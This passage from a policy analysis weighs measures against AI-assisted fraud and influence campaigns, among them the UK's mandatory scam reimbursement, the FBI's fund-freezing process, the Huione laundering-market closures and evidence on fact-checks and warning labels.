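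Detectors can still help describe a network that investigators have already found. *Disinformation Analysis and Risk Management (DISARM)* reports that the company Pangram Labs identified at least 60 AI-generated posts in Sprinter, the pro-Kremlin group on X. But one account posted up to 533 times a day, which was suspicious whether or not AI wrote the posts.

A platform that treated AI text as a sign of deception would flag innocent posts even if its AI detector were perfect. Suppose an operator uses AI to write 1,000 posts on a forum where ordinary people write 100,000, 10,000 of them with a chatbot's help. The detector would flag 11,000 posts, of which 91 per cent are innocent. Many of the innocent posts would come from people writing in a second language.

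X now labels accounts with their country of origin. The Cambridge researchers would like other platforms to do the same, but they found that many vendors sell ways around such labels.

### Which measures reach both influence and fraud?

An early measure can reach both kinds of campaign when it concerns something that both have to buy.

| Measure | Why it reaches both | Where it falls short |
| --- | --- | --- |
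| Making phone verification dearer | Both need accounts in bulk | Romance-baiting compounds already pay $70 to $100 for a profile |
| Blocking and seizing domains | Both imitate trusted websites | Scammers can move victims to a messaging app |
| Checking advertisers | Both buy access to strangers | Operators can post in groups or send cold messages |

Campaigns can also buy fake engagement. The Cambridge researchers cite a finding that about ten euros buys 90,000 fake views or 200 fake comments, which can make a propagandist look popular or a scammer look trustworthy. NATO StratCom COE, a research centre on strategic communications, found in its sixth annual test that such services were still widely available across platforms despite new EU rules.

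Checks on advertisers have the largest reported effect. PPC Land's *Google tightens phone number policy to combat fraud in ads* reports that Google suspended more than 700,000 accounts behind advertisements that used AI to impersonate public figures, and that reports of these scams fell by 90 per cent. That figure measures reports to Google, not money lost. The scammers may have changed their pitch or started advertising through another company, so the fall in total fraud was probably smaller.

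Doppelgänger abandoned its Facebook accounts after a single advertisement, so suspending such an account afterwards does not hurt the operator. Miller suggests a short delay before publication so that the platform can check the advertisement first. This would also delay honest advertisers, which would be a particular problem for a small business with something urgent to sell. The operator could also pass the check with a harmless advertisement and then change the page behind it. The Integrity Institute's *Fraudulent advertising and account integrity*, which draws on interviews with people who do this work, notes that fraud can enter at any point from account creation to what users find after they leave the platform.

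## What does breaking the late stages achieve?

The opposite advice is to defend the end of the chain, where an operator has fewer alternatives. A scammer can replace a fake account for a few cents, but the victim's money still has to reach somewhere the scammer can collect it. Sellers who advertised through spam in 2010, for example, had few banks to choose from. But a bank that questions a payment may be dealing with a customer who has trusted the scammer for months, and if the payment goes through, there is little time to get the money back.

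### Calls, texts and advertisements

Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) shows where authorised scams, in which the victim makes the payment, began in Britain in the first half of 2026. About 58 per cent began online and 16 per cent with a call or text, yet each channel accounted for 33 per cent of the money lost. On average, a scam that began with a call or text therefore cost about 3.6 times as much as one that began online.

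Singapore has one of the clearest before-and-after figures for blocking. In March 2022 it set up a registry of the names that organisations use to send texts, so that networks could stop others from using them. According to its telecoms regulator, text scams fell by 64 per cent between the last quarter of 2021 and the second quarter of 2022. The starting point was unusually high, because a wave of texts impersonating OCBC, a Singaporean bank, had cost customers millions in December 2021. The registry does not cover messaging apps, so scammers could move to them.

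UK Finance reports a trial in which British banks shared intelligence with a major platform, which then detected 30 per cent more fraudulent adverts. The value of that increase depends on how many the platform was catching before. If it had caught 20 in every hundred, it would now catch 26, and most would still get through.

### Interrupting the payment

Britain's payee name check, Confirmation of Payee, compares the name a customer types with the name on the receiving account. The largest banking groups began introducing it in 2020, covering about 90 per cent of transfers. It should help most when a scammer poses as a supplier or a bank, because the mule's account is in a different name. It should help less when the victim believes the mule is the right person to pay, as when an online "girlfriend" asks the victim to send money to a friend.

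British losses have changed in roughly this way. In 2025, losses from invoice, fake chief executive and impersonation scams fell to record lows, while purchase, investment and romance scams reached record highs. UK Finance credits the fall to banks' investment in prevention and to customer education, but nobody has isolated the effect of the name check.

Banks can also hold a suspicious payment while someone talks to the customer. The Banking Protocol trains branch staff to spot a possible victim and call the police. In 2025 it led to 12,034 emergency calls and stopped £58.8 million, or about £4,900 a call. In one case a couple had paid a roofing company £16,000 and came back to the branch for another £15,000 while the roofers waited outside in their van. The police arrested both men. Because the scheme relies on branch staff, it can't protect someone who pays by phone at home.

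Police can also warn victims who have not asked for help. FOX 7 Austin's *Crypto fraud tops FBI's annual crime report* reports that the FBI notified 3,780 victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud in 2025, and that 78 per cent of them did not know they were being scammed. One was about to sell her house to invest $500,000. The estimated savings were more than $225 million, or about $60,000 a person. That estimate relies on guesses about how much more people would have lost, but the 78 per cent is good evidence that a warning late in the scam can still tell victims something new.

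### Making banks pay

A bank has less reason to interrupt a scam if the customer bears the loss. Suppose a control costs c a year and prevents scam losses of L, and the bank would otherwise bear a share s of those losses. A bank that looks only at its own accounts will buy the control when

s × L > c

Before October 2024, many British banks followed a voluntary repayment code. Its members repaid 68 per cent of the money their customers lost in 2023, and other firms repaid 17 per cent. The bank that received the money generally paid nothing. Since October 2024, banks and other payment firms have had to repay eligible victims up to £85,000 per claim, and the sending and receiving firms each pay half. Seers reported for Reuters in June 2026 that no other country requires this.

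Suppose a control costs £1 million a year and prevents £3 million of losses. A sending firm that repaid 17 per cent of losses would have saved about £0.5 million, so it would have rejected the control. A firm that bears half would save £1.5 million and buy it. But if the control cost £2 million, neither firm would buy it alone, although it would prevent more than it cost. By the same arithmetic, the rule did little to strengthen sending-side controls at banks that were already repaying most losses. Its main effect should be on firms outside the old code and on controls against mule accounts.

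Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) found roughly this pattern. The Payment Systems Regulator commissioned the evaluation to assess its own rule on authorised push payment (APP) scams. Firms outside the code were more likely to describe major new investment. One said the rule had prompted a review led by its chief executive. That firm added machine-learning models, payment holds and closer monitoring of incoming money, and its losses were about half what it had forecast.

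Frontier Economics estimated that the value of scams sent over Faster Payments, Britain's main system for instant transfers, was 21 per cent lower in the rule's first year than in 2023. Scam losses per £1 million sent fell from £181 to £116. The share of losses that banks repaid rose from 54 to 65 per cent, but their total repayments stayed about the same because losses fell.

The rule applied to all firms at once, so the analysts had no unaffected group for comparison. Their best evidence is that the firms with the worst records improved most. The five with the highest rates of incoming scam money cut those rates by between 52 and 94 per cent, while the five with the lowest rates cut theirs by at most 23 per cent. This pattern is consistent with the incentive, but firms with unusually bad figures often improve anyway, and those with weak controls had the most room to improve.

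Another problem is that losses fell before the rule started in October 2024. Plenitude Consulting's *Final APP scam performance data released by PSR* gives losses for the first half of that year as 18 per cent lower than a year earlier. Firms may have acted early, since the regulator had finalised the rule in December 2023, but the fall may also have had other causes. The interviews make it likely that the rule contributed to the 21 per cent fall, but not that it caused all of it.

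### Did losses fall or move?

UK Finance reported that authorised scam losses rose by 19 per cent in 2025. This seems to contradict the evaluation, but Frontier Economics dates a scam by when the victim paid, and UK Finance by when the bank closed the claim. Victims of investment scams may take 18 months on average to report them, so many claims closed in 2025 were for payments made before the rule.

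This explanation fits 2026 less well. In the first half of the year, authorised losses rose another 22 per cent, to £316 million, and cases rose 25 per cent. About 69 per cent of the cases were purchase scams, which people usually notice when the goods fail to arrive. Frontier Economics had already found that the number of scam payments rose again in spring and summer 2025, mostly in low-value scams. The rule may therefore have reduced large thefts more than small ones, or its early gains may be fading.

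Some losses also moved to payments the rule doesn't cover, which include international transfers, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, and payments between a customer's own accounts.

| Authorised scam losses, personal accounts | 2023 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| International transfers | £21 million | £60 million |
| Payments to crypto exchanges | about £59 million | about £153 million |

The jump in international losses is a stronger sign of displacement than the rise in crypto losses, because international losses had been fairly stable from 2020 to 2023. Crypto losses had been rising since spring 2023, before the rule was final, and the rise is probably due in large part to the growth of crypto itself. The consumer group Which? also points to a sharp rise in scam transfers between accounts at the same bank, which the scheme also doesn't cover.

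Critics of reimbursement also expected moral hazard: customers would take less care, or invent scams, once they knew the bank would pay. Frontier Economics found little sign of this. Banks rejected about 3 per cent of claims by value because the customer had been careless and 0.5 per cent because the customer had lied. The Payment Systems Regulator (PSR, 2026) likewise saw no indication that people had become much less cautious over the rule's first 18 months.

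These tests are weak. Banks told the evaluators that the carelessness exception was hard to use, so few rejections may not mean few careless customers. Only 24 per cent of consumers in a January 2025 survey knew the policy existed. People who don't know about the policy can't become less careful because of it, so moral hazard could still grow as awareness does.

Honest customers pay for the controls in delays and extra questions. Use of Faster Payments kept growing, and the extra checks fell mainly on riskier payments, such as those to crypto exchanges. Frontier Economics put no price on the inconvenience, which matters because the overall balance is close:

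| Estimate | Millions of pounds a year |
| --- | --- |
| Fall in scams covered by the rule | +73 |
| Extra costs to firms | −44 to −56 |
| Likely fall in scams that victims had not yet reported | +18 |
| Rise in international scams, if the rule caused all of it | −39 |
| Balance | −4 to +8 |

Before the rule began, the regulator had estimated that friction and delay would cost consumers £6 million to £25 million a year. Subtracting that leaves a net result between a £29 million loss and a £2 million gain. But scams would probably have grown without the rule, partly because of AI, and these figures leave out victims' distress. The case for the rule is stronger as protection for victims than on economic grounds, because the economic case depends largely on how much growth in scams it prevented, which nobody can observe.

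### Who should carry the liability?

The banks' main objection is that they pay for crimes that start elsewhere. In their reply to the evaluation, UK Finance staff wrote that reimbursement "is not stopping fraud" and that online and telecoms companies should take more responsibility. The banks have an interest in sharing the bill, but the inequality above supports their argument. A social media company that bears none of the loss has s equal to zero, so scam losses give it no reason to buy a control at any price.

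Australia's parliament passed the Scams Prevention Framework in February 2025. It spreads the duty to act against scams across several sectors, with banks, telecoms companies and digital platforms intended to be the first. Businesses that the government designates must take reasonable steps to prevent, detect and disrupt scams, and face fines of around A$50 million for serious failures. Victims can seek compensation from a business that breached its duties, but banks do not have to repay every eligible victim automatically.

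A British bank pays for a scam even if its controls were reasonable, so it benefits from preventing any scam, including ones regulators would not have thought to require it to stop. An Australian company has a weaker incentive because it can limit its risk by doing what the rules demand, but those rules can also apply to the platform that ran the advertisement. If the British government added duties for platforms, as the banks want, it could keep the stronger incentive at the payment stage and also cover the stage where most cases begin.

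### Chasing the money after it leaves

Once a payment has gone through, defenders have to recover the money before the criminal moves it on. The FBI calls its process for this the Financial Fraud Kill Chain. Here "kill chain" refers to the defender's own steps, as in the original military use. The FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process* describes how its Recovery Asset Team, set up in February 2018, handles transfers within the United States. If a complaint meets the criteria, the team sends the transaction details to a contact at the recipient's bank and asks for the account to be frozen. Once the bank replies, the team alerts the relevant FBI field office.

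In 2025 the FBI team handled 3,900 incidents involving $1.16 billion and froze $679 million, or 58 per cent, according to the news site Security Point Break (2026). British sending firms recovered only 16 per cent of the value of reimbursable scams after the new rule began. This comparison overstates the FBI's advantage, because its team took only cases that met its criteria and the frozen money has not necessarily gone back to the victims. The average FBI case involved about $300,000, so these were mostly large transfers.

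The $679 million is also only about 3 per cent of the losses Americans reported to the FBI that year. If a victim discovers the fraud weeks later, the money has probably left the first account, so the process suits business email compromise better than romance-baiting.

Criminals also exploit victims' hope of getting their money back. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports more than 10,500 complaints in 2025 about recovery scams like "False Witness", which used fake law firms. Estimated losses reached $1.4 billion, more than twice what the FBI's team froze. In one scheme, fraudsters posed as staff of the FBI's complaint centre.

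### Huione, Tudou and the Prince Group

Many scam compounds hired their launderers through Huione Guarantee, a Telegram marketplace that held the buyer's payment in escrow. In May 2025 the US Treasury moved to designate its parent, Huione Group, a "primary money laundering concern", and Telegram banned thousands of the market's channels. Huione then announced its closure.

The trade moved almost at once to a rival, Tudou Guarantee. CryptoSlate's *Dark market activity on Telegram persists despite $27B Huione ban*, drawing on the blockchain analysis company Elliptic, reports that payments into Huione fell to near zero. Within six weeks Tudou had more than doubled its users and was taking in as much as Huione had before. Huione had bought 30 per cent of Tudou the previous December. A commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, calls the closure "closer to a rebranding" and puts Tudou's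 subsequent transactions at $14.6 billion.

Tudou wound down in January 2026, after governments acted against the Prince Group, a Cambodian conglomerate. Britain and the United States sanctioned the group in 2025, accusing it of using forced labour in at least ten scam compounds. US prosecutors also sought to forfeit about 127,000 bitcoin, then worth some $15 billion, from its chairman, Chen Zhi, and a joint Cambodian and Chinese operation arrested him in January 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Scam Marketplace Tudou Guarantee Shutters Telegram Ops* reports that Elliptic linked Tudou's collapse to the sanctions.

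Even then, the business moved to other platforms. The security company Flare, in *The Tudou Succession*, names Tiancheng, Ouyi and Timi as the platforms that divided it. Elliptic's founder, Tom Robinson, told The Hacker News' *Tudou Guarantee Marketplace* (2026) that another market, Xinbi Guarantee, had recovered and grown since Telegram acted against it, that about as many markets were operating as before, and that Telegram had stopped acting against them.

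These markets were easier to replace than the spammers' banks because closing them left the launderers in business, needing only a new place to meet customers, and Huione had prepared one. Arrests remove people and forfeiture takes profits, both of which are harder to replace than channels, but the evidence on these measures comes from a single case. The commission launderers charge would be a better measure of disruption than any one market's volume, since a shortage of launderers should push it up.

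### Amplification and belief

The late stages of an influence operation are the spread of its material and its effect on the audience. During the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta reduced the spread of posts by removing reshares from some Facebook users' feeds for three months. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) found, in *Reshares on social media amplify political news but do not detectably affect beliefs or opinions*, that these users saw much less political news, including from untrustworthy sources. Their political attitudes did not change detectably, and they knew less about the news. The experiment covered ordinary political content. An operation's lies might affect opinion more, or be too rare to affect it.

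X's Community Notes let users write corrections, which appear under a post if people who usually disagree rate them helpful. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) compared posts that received a note with estimates of how those posts would have spread without one. After a note appeared, reposts were about 46 per cent lower and views 14 per cent lower. Over a post's whole life, reposts fell by about 11 per cent. Together, these figures imply that roughly three-quarters of the reposts a post would have received without a note came before the note appeared.

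Labels that appear with a story avoid this delay. *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers* (Martel and Rand, 2024) pooled 21 experiments with about 14,000 participants. Labels cut belief in false headlines by 28 per cent and willingness to share them by 25 per cent. Among participants who trusted fact-checkers least, the reductions were 13 and 17 per cent. Most of the false headlines in these experiments carried a label, a share no platform could match.

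Putting warnings on only some false headlines can make people find the unlabelled false ones more believable, as Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) found in *The Implied Truth Effect*. An operator that floods a platform with varied AI-written stories would benefit from this effect, since fact-checkers would reach a smaller share of them.

Fact-checks work well when people read them. *The global effectiveness of fact-checking* (Porter and Wood, 2021) tested 22 of them in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and Britain. The fact-checks improved the accuracy of participants' beliefs by 0.59 points on a five-point scale, and most effects were still visible more than two weeks later. The false claims had reduced accuracy by less than 0.07 points. But the study showed participants the fact-checks, and an operation's real audience may never see a correction.

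Advance warnings, or "prebunking", teach people to recognise manipulation before they meet it. *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues, 2022) tested short videos as YouTube advertisements and found that viewers were about 5 per cent better at recognising manipulation techniques when asked within a day. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) found that the effect of texts and videos can last a month, that the effect of games faded sooner, and that reminders slowed the decline. A government that expects an operation before an election should therefore warn people in the last few weeks and repeat the warning.

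### A payment can be stopped

Fraud against a bank customer ends in a payment with a date, an amount and a recipient. A bank can hold the payment, a court can freeze it, and a regulator can decide who bears the loss. Payment records also make it possible to measure how well defences work, as in the British debate over whether scams fell by 21 per cent. Influence campaigns have no equivalent final event, because someone may come to believe a claim over months and from several sources. No institution can reverse that change or make whoever allowed it financially liable.

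In an influence operation, the step most like a payment is when someone with an audience decides to repeat the operation's story. An editor who checks whether Dr Godsin exists can stop an article much as a bank stops a transfer, but this only works against operations that need such a person. Defenders can also reduce people's exposure to the story or help them resist it, though the measured effects are modest or brief. The operation's own effects may be brief too, as with the AI persuasion that had mostly faded five to ten months later, but an operator trying to sway a vote needs them to last only until polling day.

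| Measure | Stage | Measured effect | Displacement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Registry of text senders (Singapore) | Delivery | Text scams down 64%, from an unusually high level | Messaging apps remain open |
| Shared intelligence on adverts (UK) | Delivery | 30% more scam adverts detected in a trial | Not measured |
| Branch staff calling police (UK) | Payment | £58.8 million stopped in 2025 | Online payments remain open |
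| FBI warnings to crypto victims | Payment | $225 million saved, by estimate | Not measured |
| Mandatory reimbursement (UK) | Payment | Covered scams down 21% by value, partly because of the rule | International scam losses up £39 million a year, at least partly |
| Financial Fraud Kill Chain (US) | After payment | 58% of the money in selected cases frozen | Not measured |
| Closure of Huione Guarantee | Laundering | Its inflows fell to near zero | Tudou matched its volume within six weeks |
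| Removing reshared posts | Amplification | Much less political news seen; no detectable change in attitudes | Not measured |
| Community Notes | Amplification | Reposts down 46% after a note, 11% overall | Not measured |
| Warning labels | Belief | Belief in false headlines down 28% | Unlabelled falsehoods gain credibility |
| Fact-checks | Belief | Accuracy up 0.59 points out of 5; most effects last over two weeks | Operators can switch to new claims |
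| Advance warnings | Belief | About 5% better recognition; texts and videos can work for a month | Operators can use techniques the warning left out |
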